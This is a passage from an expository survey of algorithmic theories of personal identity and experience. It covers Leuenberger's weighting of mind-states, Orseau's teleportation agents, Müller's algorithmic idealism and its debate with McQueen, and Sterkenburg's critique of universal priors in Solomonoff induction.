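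Leuenberger replaces R with the weight $w(b\mid a)$. He takes the expected weight that a traveller, one day before the journey, gives to the mind-state one day after it. He then divides this by the expected weight between two states two days apart when the person stays at home. If the ratio is close to one, the machine is an acceptable way to travel, but if it is close to zero, stepping in is "equivalent to suicide". He proposes the same test for uploading, in which a scan destroys the brain and a computer runs the mind from then on.

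He does not calculate the ratio, but for a perfect replica it follows from the form of the weight, which depends only on the strings $a$ and $b$. The string does not include the matter that carries the mind-state, so a replica that wakes in exactly the state the traveller would otherwise have been in has exactly the same weight. A day on Mars will then change the string, but a passenger who arrived by rocket and formed the same memories would have the same string. A fair test therefore compares the replica with the rocket passenger, and the ratio is one. Uploading is harder to judge, because the upload's state may differ from the brain's and because the program that reads a mind out of a computer may be longer or shorter than the one that reads it out of a brain.

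Comparing averages, as Leuenberger's test does, would give the wrong answer if physics involves chance. Suppose that the traveller spends the day after arrival watching 20 coin flips and remembers them all. About a million mind-states are then possible at the end of the day, and they share the original weight, so the average weight is about a millionth of what it would have been without the flips. By Leuenberger's test, watching coin flips is nearly as bad as suicide. But the total weight of the possible outcomes, which is what enters $V(a)$, has not changed. Leuenberger avoids the problem by assuming deterministic physics, in which the program for the universe computes the flips without needing extra bits to specify them. Comparing totals instead of averages would solve the problem whether or not physics is deterministic.

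Laurent Orseau analysed teleportation independently in two papers for the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence* (edited by Goertzel, Orseau and Snaider, 2014). His world has numbered slots that can each hold an agent, and the environment can copy agents between slots or delete them. In his first experiment, an agent can stay where it is for a reward of $R'$ or let the environment move it to another slot for a reward of $R$. In the second, the environment makes a copy of the agent in the new slot. The copy receives $R$, and the original gets a reward of zero for one more step before the environment deletes it. The agent's choice depends on whose future rewards it counts as its own.

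| Agent | Move | Copy, then delete the original |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the rewards of all its copies | Accepts if $R > R'$ | Accepts if $R > 11R'$ (discount 0.9) |
| Counts the rewards in its present slot | Refuses | Refuses |
| AIXI, after suitable experience | Accepts if $R > R'$ | Accepts if $R > R'$ |

The factor of 11 comes from compounding. At each step the first agent divides its concern equally between its copies, so with a discount of $\gamma$ a life of constant copying is worth $R/(2-\gamma)$, and a life of staying put is worth $R'/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent would prefer copying only if its reward were more than 101 times the reward for staying put. AIXI never expects to be deleted, because an agent that is still there to make a choice has always been the copy that survived, and its record contains only successful journeys.

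Leuenberger's weight gives a result close to the first agent's. While both copies exist, a program that continues $a$ has to specify one of them, which takes one bit and halves the weight. The program can avoid the extra bit by selecting the copy that still exists a day later.

### Cooperation in a single round

Leuenberger also claims that algorithmically similar agents who accept his theory would cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the selfish agents of classical game theory defect. One can check this claim using the payoffs from Meulemans and colleagues, in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing.

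Let $\lambda$ be the weight of the other player's utility relative to one's own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth $2 + 2\lambda$ and defecting is worth 3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth $3\lambda$ and defecting is worth $1 + \lambda$. In both cases cooperation is better exactly when $\lambda$ exceeds 1/2, which happens when the other player's later state takes less than one bit more to specify than one's own. An exact copy meets this condition, but two people, or two programs with different memories, almost certainly do not, however similar they seem.

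Agents can also cooperate without any concern for each other. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues cooperate because they take their own choice as evidence of what a similar player will do. This is evidential decision theory, which recommends the action one would be most pleased to learn one had taken. If the other player makes the same choice with probability $p$, a purely selfish agent expects $2p$ from cooperating and $3 - 2p$ from defecting, so it cooperates if $p$ is above 3/4. Two programs with the same decision procedure and very different memories could easily make the same choice that often, although $\lambda$ would be practically zero.

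Leuenberger's claim can also draw on this second route, but only once a gap in the theory is filled. Once $a$ is given, all weights and utilities in $V(a)$ are fixed, and an agent in that state has nothing left to maximise. Leuenberger merely advises readers to treat this like the paradox of free will elsewhere in science. One way to make sense of a decision is to compare two possible present mind-states, one about to cooperate and one about to defect, and prefer the one with the higher $V$. Orseau and Ring suggest something similar when they write that only the processes that define an agent's initial program exercise genuine choice. On this reading, the two mind-states also differ in what they imply about the other player, and $V$ automatically includes that evidence.

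### Egoism, utilitarianism and the ratio Λ

The most ambitious application, which Leuenberger calls Universal Algorithmic Ethics, concerns what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called the "profoundest problem of ethics". Sidgwick could not determine whether it is more rational to pursue one's own happiness or everyone's. Leuenberger calls an agent rational if it aims to maximise $V(a)$, and points out that the definition of the weight allows $a$ and $b$ to belong to different people. How much a rational agent should care about others then becomes a factual question about program lengths.

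An egoist can object that other people's utilities enter $V(a)$ only because Leuenberger adds up everything on the tape, whoever it belongs to. Someone who adds up only their own later states can reject the larger sum as their own good without making a mistake about the tape or program lengths. The theory gives the weight others should have for an agent who accepts $V$ as the goal, but it does not show that an agent must accept it.

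For those who do, Leuenberger proposes a single number to decide between the two policies. Let $Z$ be a group of minds on the same kind of hardware, such as all human lives. Write $\alpha_T$ for the mind-state of agent $\alpha$ at time $T$, and $\beta_{T+\delta}$ for that of agent $\beta$ at some later time. The ratio is

$$\Lambda_Z = \operatorname*{average}_{\alpha,\,T}\ \frac{\operatorname{average}_{\beta,\,\delta}\; w(\beta_{T+\delta}\mid\alpha_T)}{\operatorname{average}_{\delta}\; w(\alpha_{T+\delta}\mid\alpha_T)}.$$

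The ratio $\Lambda_Z$ compares the weight an agent gives to a typical later state in the group with the weight it gives to its own later states. Leuenberger holds that egoism within the group is more rational if $\Lambda_Z$ is very close to zero, and utilitarianism if it is close to one. He expects the ratio to be about the same at any reasonable level of detail, and leaves finding its value to future research.

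Some invented figures show that the first half of this rule is wrong. Suppose that, given your present state, one of your own later states costs 30 bits and a later state of any given stranger costs 65. These figures are in line with the earlier estimates of about 35 bits for a moment in a life and 33 for a person. Each stranger then counts $2^{-35}$ as much as you do, or about three parts in a hundred billion, and $\Lambda_Z$ is as close to zero as anyone could ask. Yet there are eight billion strangers, and together they count

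$$8\times10^9 \times 2^{-35} \approx 0.23$$

times as much as you, or nearly a quarter. If an action costs you one unit of utility and gives everyone else five, it raises $V(a)$ by about 0.16. An egoist would refuse to take it and so would fail to maximise $V$. A utilitarian would fail as well, for instance by giving up one unit so that a single stranger can have two.

The theory recommends neither policy. An agent that maximises $V(a)$ multiplies each person's gain by that person's weight and compares the sum with its own loss. In a choice that affects a hundred people, the strangers in the example count for practically nothing, and the egoist will nearly always act as the theory recommends. But a choice that affects a large part of humanity depends on $\Lambda_Z$ times the number of people affected, so even a ratio that looks negligible can be decisive.

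An average over strangers can also mislead, because the few who most resemble the agent will dominate it. Suppose one stranger in a thousand takes 45 bits to specify and the rest still take 65. The ratio of the average stranger's weight to the agent's rises to about $3\times10^{-8}$, which is still very close to zero, but strangers as a whole now count about 240 times as much as the agent.

The logarithmic gap matters here too. If the figure of 65 bits is $K(b\mid a)$, and 20 of those bits serve only to recover $a^*$, the correct figure for a stranger is 45 bits. If your own later states don't need those extra bits, all strangers together count some 240,000 times as much as you, instead of a quarter as much. In this extreme case, the error in Leuenberger's last step is large enough to reverse the conclusion. The constant factors that the derivation leaves open could also reverse it. He suggests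 that researchers remove them by agreeing on one model of computation.

### Compassion and inverted utilities

Leuenberger distinguishes his ethics from compassion and from instincts that evolved because relatives share genes. He imagines a machine that makes everyone except its user miserable while convincing the user that the others feel wonderful. An agent that helps others only because it shares their apparent feelings would gladly switch the machine on. An agent that gives weight to their actual mind-states would not, and Leuenberger considers this second agent morally superior.

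This is hard to reconcile with his answer to another worry, that the theory might require us to stop caring about someone we love who turns out to be algorithmically remote. He replies that our attachment makes their fate affect our own future happiness, which does have weight. But the machine exploits this kind of reason. If the loved one's own states have almost no weight, an agent that maximises $V$ would have little objection to a device that makes them suffer and hides it from us.

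Another objection is that an agent's utility function could subtract the happiness of others instead of adding it, so that their suffering would count as a gain. Leuenberger replies that Occam's razor favours a function that treats all mind-states alike, because one that subtracts others' happiness must contain information to tell the agent apart from everyone else, which makes it more complex.

The reply has some force against a spiteful function that must specify its owner from scratch, which takes about 33 bits. But $V(a)$ already has $a$ as an input, so the function needs only a short instruction to reverse the sign for minds unlike $a$, and the penalty may shrink to a few bits. The reply also fails against a function that reverses the sign for everyone, including its owner. This function treats all agents alike and needs perhaps one extra instruction, yet it assigns positive value to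 all suffering.

Occam's razor is a rule for choosing between hypotheses, not between goals. Leuenberger defines $u(b)$ as the pleasure minus the suffering in $b$, so the inverted function is false about how $b$ feels, and we can reject it without appealing to simplicity. But a spiteful agent can know the correct value of $u(b)$ and still want it to be low.

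## The view that universal induction governs what a mind experiences next

Neither UDASSA nor Leuenberger's theory gives the probability that one mind-state follows another, a gap Dai had pointed out. The physicist Markus Müller makes that probability the foundation of a theory of physics. He worked out the mathematics in *Law without law*. *Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2025) explains the idea with few formulas and gives it its current name.

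Müller begins with a dying patient who has paid a company to scan their brain and run it as a simulation. The patient asks whether they will really wake up in it. The doctor knows that there is a body now and will be a running program later, along with all the other relevant physical facts, but these facts don't settle the question. Asking the simulated person afterwards would not help, because they would claim to be the patient in either case. If there are several copies, a rule that gives each one equal odds fails when a machine makes infinitely many, each slightly less like the original than the one before. Jones and Müller (2024), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, call the general problem Restriction A: a physical theory cannot always give a joint probability for what all the agents in a situation will observe. For a single agent, Müller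 proposes a new law that supplies the missing probability.

### An unembedded pattern

The theory has two postulates. The first is that a person at any moment is a pattern, which Müller calls a self state, and that everything about the person at that moment depends on this pattern alone. The pattern includes unconscious memories as well as experiences. A self state is a mind-state in the sense used so far, except that it need not belong to a mind. A patient under anaesthetic has one, and so does the Earth, if one divides the layer within a kilometre of sea level into about $10^{45}$ cubes a nanometre wide and writes down what each contains.

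Many philosophers agree that a mind is a pattern, but they hold that it is located in a particular brain at a particular place in the universe. Müller drops the second claim and calls the pattern "unembedded". On his view, if two brains hold the same pattern, there is no fact about which of them you are. In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026) explain the view by comparing the question of which brain you are to asking whether the number five is the number of fingers on your left hand or on your right. Kelvin McQueen, a philosopher and critic of the theory, has debated it with Müller.

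Under the second postulate, you pass at random from state $x$ to another state $y$, with the probability that an ideal method of induction would assign to $y$ given a complete description of $x$. Since the theory assumes no world, no earlier state of a world can cause your next experience, and the law acts directly on the pattern.

These probabilities are chances, not beliefs. *Law without law* gives the example of an insect crawling over the edge of a table. The insect has a high chance of passing into a state of falling, even though it cannot hold beliefs or compute probabilities. Its nervous system may still contain enough information to reveal the edge. Müller therefore treats universal induction as the process that governs what a mind experiences next, whereas Solomonoff used it to predict an unknown process.

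### The bit model

Müller's only worked-out version of the theory is the bit model. Self states are finite binary strings, and each step adds one bit. The chance that the next bit is $b$ is conditional algorithmic probability, rescaled so that the two possibilities add up to one:

$$P(b\mid x) = \frac{M(xb)}{M(x0)+M(x1)}.$$

Suppose $M(x) = 0.5$, $M(x0) = 0.3$ and $M(x1) = 0.1$. Without rescaling, the next bit is 0 with probability 60% and 1 with probability 20%. The remaining 20% belongs to programs that never write another bit. Rescaling changes the probabilities of 0 and 1 to 75% and 25%. The sequence can then never end, so every observer in the bit model has a next state.

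The value of $P(b\mid x)$ depends on the reference machine, and a suitable machine can make it almost any number between zero and one. Müller's theory includes the priors of all universal machines rather than singling one out as correct, and only claims that hold for all of these priors count as predictions. A user of the theory may choose any machine but must then keep it. Müller compares this with the step from classical to quantum physics. In quantum theory, not every measurement has a predetermined result, and in his theory the exact probabilities aren't determined either.

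The remaining claims are mostly about long records. Suppose that a program can check some property of each state, and that a state with the property can always have a successor with it. At each step, consider the chance that the property fails next, given that it has held so far. These chances add up to a finite total over all future lengths of the record, whichever machine one uses. Regularities therefore tend to persist, but the choice of machine affects how soon they become reliable. The theory can never provide a specific probability, such as 30%, that the patient will wake up in the simulation.

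The choice of code matters less. Swapping all zeros and ones turns one universal machine's prior into another's, so the set of priors does not change. The same is true of any computable recoding that a program can reverse and that preserves the order in which the bits arrived.

In the bit model, each state is a string that contains all the earlier ones, so nobody ever forgets anything. A brain, by contrast, holds only fragments of its past at any one moment. Müller regards this feature of the model as a defect and is working on a version with forgetting, but the theorems below apply only to the version without it.

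### Why a world appears

If you are not in a world, why does it look as though you were? Suppose that $W$ is a computable world, possibly with random events, together with a rule that finds one growing string in it, such as the record in a particular brain. Let $\mu_W$ be the probabilities with which this string grows. *Law without law* proves that

$$P\Big\{\,\big|P(b\mid x_1\ldots x_n) - \mu_W(b\mid x_1\ldots x_n)\big| \to 0\,\Big\} \;\ge\; 2^{-K(\mu_W)}.$$

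In words, there is a probability of at least $2^{-K(\mu_W)}$ that your chances will approach those of an observer inside $W$. The proof takes two steps:

1. By Solomonoff's convergence theorem, the predictions of $M$, and hence of $P$, approach those of $\mu_W$ on a set of infinite sequences that has probability one under $\mu_W$.
2. By dominance, $P$ gives every set of sequences at least $2^{-K(\mu_W)}$ times the probability that $\mu_W$ gives it. It therefore gives this set a probability of at least $2^{-K(\mu_W)}$.

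Müller calls the result "inverse Solomonoff induction". Solomonoff's original theorem assumes that a computable process generates the data and shows that universal induction will find that process. In Müller's result, universal induction generates the data, and a computable process emerges.

The exponent covers both the laws of $W$ and the rule that finds your record, which correspond to Finney's world program and locating program. A world that emerges in this way is a computation that starts from a short program and grows more complicated. An observer who reasons backwards in time will therefore find simpler and simpler states, and Müller sees the Big Bang as an example. The world is a useful fiction, but an observer cannot safely ignore it, because if $\mu_W$ assigns a high probability to pain after a brick falls on your foot, $P$ does too.

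The theorem guarantees less than this picture suggests. For a world that takes 1,000 bits to describe, it guarantees a probability of only about $10^{-301}$. Müller does not know whether the sequence converges to some computable world with probability one, though he suspects that a weaker form of convergence always occurs. The guaranteed probability is also highest for the simplest worlds, such as an endless run of zeros. Explaining why people in particular see an orderly universe requires starting from a state as rich as a person's, much as Finney had to restrict UDASSA to objects like ourselves.

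### When two observers share a world

Suppose that an observer, Alice, finds herself in such a world and meets Bob. Two probabilities now apply to Bob's next experience. $P_{3rd}$ is the probability, in Alice's world, of what the Bob in front of her will record next. $P_{1st}$ is the probability of each next state for anyone in Bob's state, which is again algorithmic probability. If the two differed greatly, Alice could be almost sure to see Bob watch the sunrise tomorrow while Bob himself was unlikely to experience one. In ordinary physics they are trivially equal, but here their agreement requires a theorem. Solomonoff's theorem, applied to $P_{3rd}$, shows that the difference tends to zero with $P_{3rd}$-probability one as Bob's record grows, provided that he never dies, forgets or stops learning.

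*Law without law* argues informally that, for a record of limited length, the two probabilities agree only if Bob's state contains enough information for induction to infer Alice's world from it. If the state's complexity is far below $K(P_{3rd})$, they will generally differ, and Bob is what Müller calls a probabilistic zombie. Suppose that Alice's laws and the rule for finding Bob take a million bits, while Bob's record consists of 1,000 patternless bits. A program that stores the record verbatim and then continues differently from Alice's world needs little more than 1,000 bits. It outweighs the program for Alice's world by a factor of about $2^{999{,}000}$, so the probabilities of what Bob experiences next need not match those in her world.

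Müller later renamed these cases "probabilistic changelings" because the old name wrongly implied that the person being observed is not conscious. The Bob whom Alice sees has a self state as real as any other, but it is a very unlikely successor to his previous state.

By the rough figures used for UDASSA, an adult human passes the test easily, with a brain state of perhaps $10^{16}$ bits, but simpler creatures might not. Nobody knows how long a program to extract minds from physics would be. If it took a billion bits, an animal whose whole state fitted into a few megabytes would be a zombie by this criterion, and the probabilities of what it experiences next could differ from what we see happen to it.

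Alice's and Bob's predictions also differ when Bob is likely to die. If a meteorite has a 99% chance of killing Bob, Alice should expect to lose him. But Bob must have some next state, so his own probabilities exclude the histories in which his record stops. In the bit model, he survives with his memories intact. Müller thinks this is probably an artefact of a model without forgetting, and speculates that with forgetting, Bob might lose his memories and start anew. In either case, the immortality comes from the second postulate, which gives every state a successor, so it is not evidence about what happens when people die.

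### Waking up in a simulation

As a rule of thumb, Müller suggests that the patient may well experience the simulated world if it is an algorithmically simple continuation of their present state. A paradise designed around their wishes would take many bits to describe, so he considers a transition to it unlikely. The likelihood of entering the simulation also depends on the other possible continuations, such as an unexpected recovery in the hospital. Whether the company runs the program hardly matters, because the simulated world exists as a mathematical object anyway, so the patient might not have needed to pay.

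*Law without law* applies the same reasoning to the ethics of simulation. It distinguishes closed simulations, which run from a fixed program and perhaps some random bits, from open ones, which take in data from outside. In a closed simulation, a simulated animal's chance of suffering depends on a program that exists mathematically whether or not anyone runs it. Müller concludes that running the simulation does no harm and stopping it kills nobody, just as watching a war documentary doesn't affect the soldiers in it. In an open simulation, the best compression of the animal's states eventually includes our world and our choices, so mistreating the animal is wrong.

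After a sudden intervention, even an open simulation probably no longer shows what the simulated person experiences. In one of Müller's examples, someone places a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit beside the house of a simulated person called Charlie, and the Charlie on the screen is astonished. But the probabilities of what Charlie experiences next depend only on Charlie's state before the rabbit appeared, and nothing in that state suggested a rabbit. Someone in that state will probably go on experiencing a world without one, unlike the Charlie on the screen. Regular interventions are different because they leave traces in Charlie's state from which induction can learn to expect more.

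This also creates a problem for ordinary morality. *Law without law* holds that Bob's chance of suffering rises if Alice decides to beat him, because events in their world affect the statistics behind that chance. That reasoning works for a general tendency to hit people, which induction could in principle detect from Bob's state. But Bob's chances depend only on his state, so a single decision that nothing in his state foreshadows cannot change them, just as the rabbit could not change Charlie's.

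Müller also rejects the argument that we probably live in a simulation if most minds do. A perfect closed simulation of our world contains the same self states as the world, so there is no fact about which one we are in. Only our next experience can differ, as it would if the Moon turned into a laughing face that introduced itself as our programmer. He predicts that this is unlikely however many simulations exist, because induction from our present states gives us no reason to expect it.

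### Boltzmann brains

A Boltzmann brain is a brain, complete with false memories, that forms through random fluctuations of matter. If the universe lasts long enough and keeps fluctuating, such brains will vastly outnumber those that evolved on planets. Suppose there is one Bob on a planet and $10^{90}$ fluctuations elsewhere match his state $x$ exactly. The philosopher Adam Elga's principle of indifference gives equal probability to all observers whom you cannot distinguish from yourself. On this principle, the odds are $10^{90}$ to one that Bob is a fluctuation and will soon experience chaos.

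Some cosmologists hope to rule out theories that predict too many Boltzmann brains, because we do not experience chaos. The physicist Sean Carroll gives a subtler reason to distrust such theories. A Boltzmann brain's memories of physics are false, so anyone who concludes from physics that they are a Boltzmann brain no longer has grounds for that conclusion. Carroll calls this cognitive instability. McQueen and Müller point out that physics gives only the number of brains, and that a principle such as Elga's is an additional assumption.

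Müller replaces counting with compressibility. Bob is neither the brain on the planet nor any of the fluctuations, so he cannot ask which one he is, only whether his next experiences will be ordinary or chaotic. A fluctuation's surroundings have nothing to do with its memories, so $x$ does not help to compress the bits $y$ that it receives next. A program that outputs 100 such bits has to list them all, so $P(y\mid x)$ is very small.

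This informal argument is not enough, because there are nearly $2^{100}$ chaotic strings of 100 bits and their probabilities add up. If each had a probability of $2^{-100}$, chaos would be almost certain. The likelihood of chaos depends on how many bits it takes to describe a change from order to chaos, and that depends on the programs that could find Bob's state in the universe. The second and third programs in the table correspond to the two that *Law without law* considers.

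| Program | Bits it needs for $x$ |
|---|---|
| Follow Bob on his planet | Only the accidents that $x$ records, since the laws supply the rest |
| Follow whatever observer-like fluctuations a simple search finds | All of $x$, because it matches only by luck |
| Search for a fluctuation in state $x$ | All of $x$, written into the program |
| Follow Bob for $n$ bits, then switch to a fluctuation in the same state | As for the first, plus $n$ and an instruction to switch |

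The second and third programs are longer than the first by as many bits as the laws of physics save in describing a human life. A large number of copies can offset some of this difference, as it does in UDASSA, but $10^{90}$ copies offset only about 299 bits.

The fourth program is a more serious rival, because it reads $x$ from the planet instead of containing it. If Bob's record has $10^{16}$ bits, specifying a typical $n$ of that size takes at least about 53 bits. If the switch takes 100 bits in all, it contributes a chance of about $10^{-30}$ that chaos begins now. The number of Boltzmann brains doesn't affect this chance, provided there is at least one. Müller's conclusion therefore still holds, and cosmologists who accept his theory cannot use that number to reject a model. However, the figure of $10^{-30}$ depends on the machine. By Müller's own standard, the prediction is only that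 such chances tend towards zero as the record grows.

### The debate with McQueen

McQueen believes in an external physical world. In July 2026 he and Müller published their debate as an adversarial collaboration, a joint project in which opponents try to resolve a disagreement. His main objection concerns the word "you" in the second postulate. He asks what it is that passes when "you" pass from $x$ to $y$. He takes two possible answers from Parfit and argues that Müller cannot accept either.

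On the ego theory, a self is a thing in its own right, and it jumps from one state to the next. This would make the number of selves definite, whereas Müller's treatment of Boltzmann brains relies on there being no such number. It would also allow a living body to be left without a self. If a relative's self made an improbable jump into a chaotic state while you were talking, the person in front of you might no longer have a self. If surgeons separated the halves of a patient's brain and each half lived on in its own body, the self could jump into only one of them, and nobody could tell which body lacked a self.

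On the bundle theory, a self is just a series of mental states with enough continuity between them. Parfit could use continuity in space and time, but unembedded patterns have no location in either. Psychological continuity doesn't pick out a single series, because states exist in which you read the next sentence, reread this one, or throw the page away, and all of them are continuous with your present state. Defining a self as a chain of highly probable transitions also fails, because nothing improbable could then happen to anyone, and because the patient with the divided brain has two equally probable successors.

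Müller replies that the theory needs no selves. It takes "What will happen to me next?" as a basic question and doesn't define "me" in other terms. Suppose a machine copies Alice, then copies each copy, and so on for $n$ rounds. This leaves $2^n$ equally conscious people, and no outside record shows which of them she became. The theory still gives her a probability for each outcome beforehand. Some of the $2^n$ will have seen such atypical things that they reject the theory, but Müller says she is very unlikely to end up as one of them. He compares this to quantum theory, which physicists use successfully without agreeing on what its probabilities mean.

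The comparison only partly helps him. Physicists can repeat a quantum experiment and count the results, but nobody can check Alice's chances this way from outside. And the assurance that *you* are unlikely to be among the unlucky copies uses the word that McQueen wants explained.

McQueen returns to Boltzmann brains in a second objection. A self state contains more than conscious experience, as in the example of the insect at the edge of the table. McQueen sees no reason why a Boltzmann brain's state should not also contain traces of its surroundings, such as the effect of heat on its outer layers. If it does, induction would predict disintegration, and $P(y\mid x)$ would be high. Defining the state to exclude these traces would be an ad hoc way to get the desired answer.

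Müller answers that matter in a state of nearly maximal entropy has almost no correlations between its parts. The vast majority of the fluctuations that match a given $x$ will therefore be almost independent of their surroundings, in both their conscious and unconscious parts. He accepts that exceptions are possible, and that agents who know only the conscious part of their state will sometimes be badly surprised.

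This reply answers the cosmologists, whose argument also relies on typical Boltzmann brains. It doesn't fully answer McQueen, who asks what to believe about the hidden part of one's own state. Appealing to the majority of fluctuations is a form of counting, which is not a guide to experience under the theory. Applying the universal prior to the hidden part too would fit the theory better. A state that already records the onset of chaos takes extra bits to describe, because the description has to include the switch, as in the last row of the table.

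McQueen and Müller agreed that both objections are valid, but that neither requires changing the postulates. The theory needs more work on what its chances mean, particularly because repeated experiments cannot test them in the usual way. It also needs an account of how agents should form beliefs when they know only part of their own state. The debate cleared up a misunderstanding among critics, who had claimed that the theory predicts boring lives because the most compressible future is the most probable. A simple deterministic rule can produce behaviour that surprises everyone who watches it, as some cellular automata do. McQueen and Müller call the collaboration a success by the standard they had set, which was to produce insights that go substantially beyond earlier publications on the theory. They leave readers to decide whether the theory has met the objections.

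## The view that no prior over programs is universal

Müller's second postulate relies on an ideal method of induction, and UDASSA and Leuenberger's theory both use that method's prior. Philosophers have doubted since the 1960s that such a method exists, and Sterkenburg makes the fullest recent case against it. He accepts the theorems about the universal prior but denies that they justify calling it universal.

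### A pattern that every predictor misses

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam attacked Rudolf Carnap's attempt to turn inductive reasoning into a formal logic. Putnam argued that such a logic should eventually detect every computable pattern, and that it should itself be computable, since otherwise nobody could follow it. He proved that no method meets both conditions.

For any computable predictor, the proof constructs a computable sequence on which the predictor never does better than a coin flip. Each bit of the sequence is chosen so that the predictor, given the earlier bits, assigns it a probability of at most 1/2. The sequence is computable because the predictor is.

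Laplace's rule of succession, for example, estimates the probability of a 1 as $(k+1)/(t+2)$ after $t$ bits that include $k$ ones. If we write a 0 whenever there is a tie, the construction goes as follows.

| Bits so far | Predicted probability of a 1 | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |

The resulting sequence is 010101..., an obvious pattern. Laplace's rule has a log loss of at least 1,000 bits on the first thousand bits, while a program that prints the alternation has zero loss. A programmer could modify the predictor to handle alternation, but the improved predictor would be a new program, and there would be another sequence that it predicts badly.

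A predictor that isn't computable can do better. One such predictor gives the $i$th computable probability measure a positive weight $w_i$ and predicts with the weighted average of all of them. Its log loss exceeds that of the $i$th measure by at most $-\log w_i$ on every sequence. Sterkenburg compares this guarantee to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach argued that nobody can prove induction will succeed, but that it will if any method does. Putnam's result undermines the comparison, because the weighted average isn't computable and so isn't available to us if we can use only computable methods.

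One can instead defend the average by assuming that nature is computable, in which case the average will learn whatever process generates the data. This is a substantial assumption about the world. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature, as far as he knows, isn't subject to the computability restrictions of statisticians.

### How Solomonoff induction escapes, and what it costs

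Solomonoff and Levin's approach avoids Putnam's argument by using semimeasures, just as computer science avoids an older argument by allowing programs that run forever. Suppose that $f_1, f_2, \ldots$ is a computable list of all programs that always halt with a number. The function $g(n) = f_n(n) + 1$ would then be computable but would differ from every program on the list, so no such list exists. If the list may include programs that run forever, the contradiction disappears, because $f_n(n)$ may have no value to add 1 to. Similarly, the probabilities that a semimeasure assigns to the possible next symbols may sum to less than 1. Because of this, the class of semimeasures that a computer can approximate from below contains a member, $M$, that dominates the whole class.

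However, predictions are ratios of values of $M$, and these ratios cannot all be approximated from below. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, proved this first, and Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof. Suppose that a computer could approximate the predictions from below. It could then generate the following sequence:

1. Start with a run of ones. For every possible length of the run, approximate the predicted probability of another 1, until one of these estimates exceeds 1/2. This must happen eventually, because the predictor learns the all-ones sequence.
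2. End the run at that length and write a 0.
3. Start another run of ones, wait for the same signal, write another 0, and continue in this way forever.

This sequence is computable, so the predictor should converge on it. But it infinitely often gives 1 a probability above 1/2 when the next symbol is 0, so the supposition is false. A computer can at best produce estimates that eventually settle on the right value, with no way to tell when they have. Adding all predictors of this weaker kind to the class does not help, because Putnam's original argument, supplemented with a device that decides whether programs halt, then applies to them. Together, the two arguments block every further extension of the same sort.

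Defenders might say that Solomonoff induction at least comes close to meeting both of Putnam's conditions. Sterkenburg replies that one could equally say it fails both, and that if the conditions are real requirements, there is no universal method of prediction.

The theories of mind-states can partly avoid this argument. Your chances in algorithmic idealism and your measure in UDASSA don't depend on whether anyone can compute them, so both theories can drop Putnam's second condition. But then they need another reason for choosing $M$, because the average over all computable measures is also reliable and is a proper probability measure. A machine that could decide whether programs halt would yield yet another prior. For example, it could print the first million bits of Chaitin's $\Omega$ from a short program, while an ordinary machine would need a program of about a million bits.

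*Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, an online post, argues that every prior gives some object too little probability. For any distribution $P$, consider the first object whose probability under $P$ is below some extremely small number. This description is short, so Occam's razor seems to require giving the object a higher probability than $P$ does. A reader objected that nobody can use the description to compute the object. The author replied that we can't rule out a physics that would let someone build a device to find it. The objection holds if only computable descriptions count, but that restriction needs its own defence.

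### Dominance without simplicity

Supporters often present Solomonoff's theory as a justification of Occam's razor. Sterkenburg argues that the theorems don't depend on simplicity. The predictor converges because it dominates its rivals, and it dominates them as long as each has a positive weight, whether or not the weights favor simple hypotheses.

A representation theorem strengthens his point by showing that choosing a program's bits with a biased coin yields, with suitable universal machines, exactly the same class of priors as choosing them with a fair coin. With a biased coin, a longer program can have more weight than a shorter one. If the coin gives a 1 with probability 0.9, the four-bit program 1111 has a weight of $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$, while the one-bit program 0 has a weight of 0.1. The link between weight and length therefore depends on how these priors are written down.

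Some preference for simplicity remains, because weights with a finite total must eventually approach zero, as they did for Hibbard's environments. But this preference can have any finite number of exceptions, and it doesn't imply that a 120-bit hypothesis should get a millionth of the weight of a 100-bit one.

Predictions are still guaranteed to converge without that exact ratio, but the theories of mind-states depend on it. Leuenberger needs it to say how much a stranger counts, and UDASSA needs it to compare the measures of two observers.

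### A 20-bit difference on two machines

By the invariance theorem, switching between two reference machines chosen in advance changes the complexity of any string by at most a constant $c$. Sterkenburg points out that if we choose the string first, a suitable pair of machines can make the ratio of its two prior probabilities "literally anything". A fixed constant loses its importance only as a sequence grows, because the difference in complexity per bit between the two machines then shrinks toward zero.

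*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) calculates that, if we rescale the weights to add up to one, changing the machine can increase a hypothesis's weight by a factor of up to $4^c$. A factor of $2^c$ comes from the change in the hypothesis's own complexity, and another $2^c$ comes from the change in the total. With $c = 100$, $4^c$ is about $10^{60}$.

Suppose that mind-state $b$ has a complexity of $k$ bits on machine $U$, and mind-state $b'$ has a complexity of $k + 20$. Judged by their shortest programs, $b$ has about a million times the weight of $b'$. Now let the shortest program for $b'$ begin with a 100-bit instruction $s$ that no comparably short program for $b$ uses. Define a second machine $V$ by

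$$V(0p) = U(p), \qquad V(1p) = U(sp).$$

A leading 0 makes $V$ run the rest of the program as $U$ would, and a leading 1 stands for $s$. Complexities on $V$ and $U$ differ by at most 99 bits. But $b$ now takes $k + 1$ bits and $b'$ takes $k - 79$, so their order has reversed, and $b'$ has $2^{80}$ (about $10^{24}$) times the weight of $b$.

$V$ is $U$ with one extra abbreviation, and stricter definitions of universality don't exclude it. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) contrasts Kolmogorov's requirement with Solomonoff's stronger one. Kolmogorov required that no other machine's shortest programs be shorter than the chosen machine's by more than a constant. Solomonoff required that, for every other machine, some fixed string at the start of the program make the chosen machine behave like that machine. $V$ meets Solomonoff's requirement if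 $U$ does, because a leading 0 makes $V$ behave like $U$.

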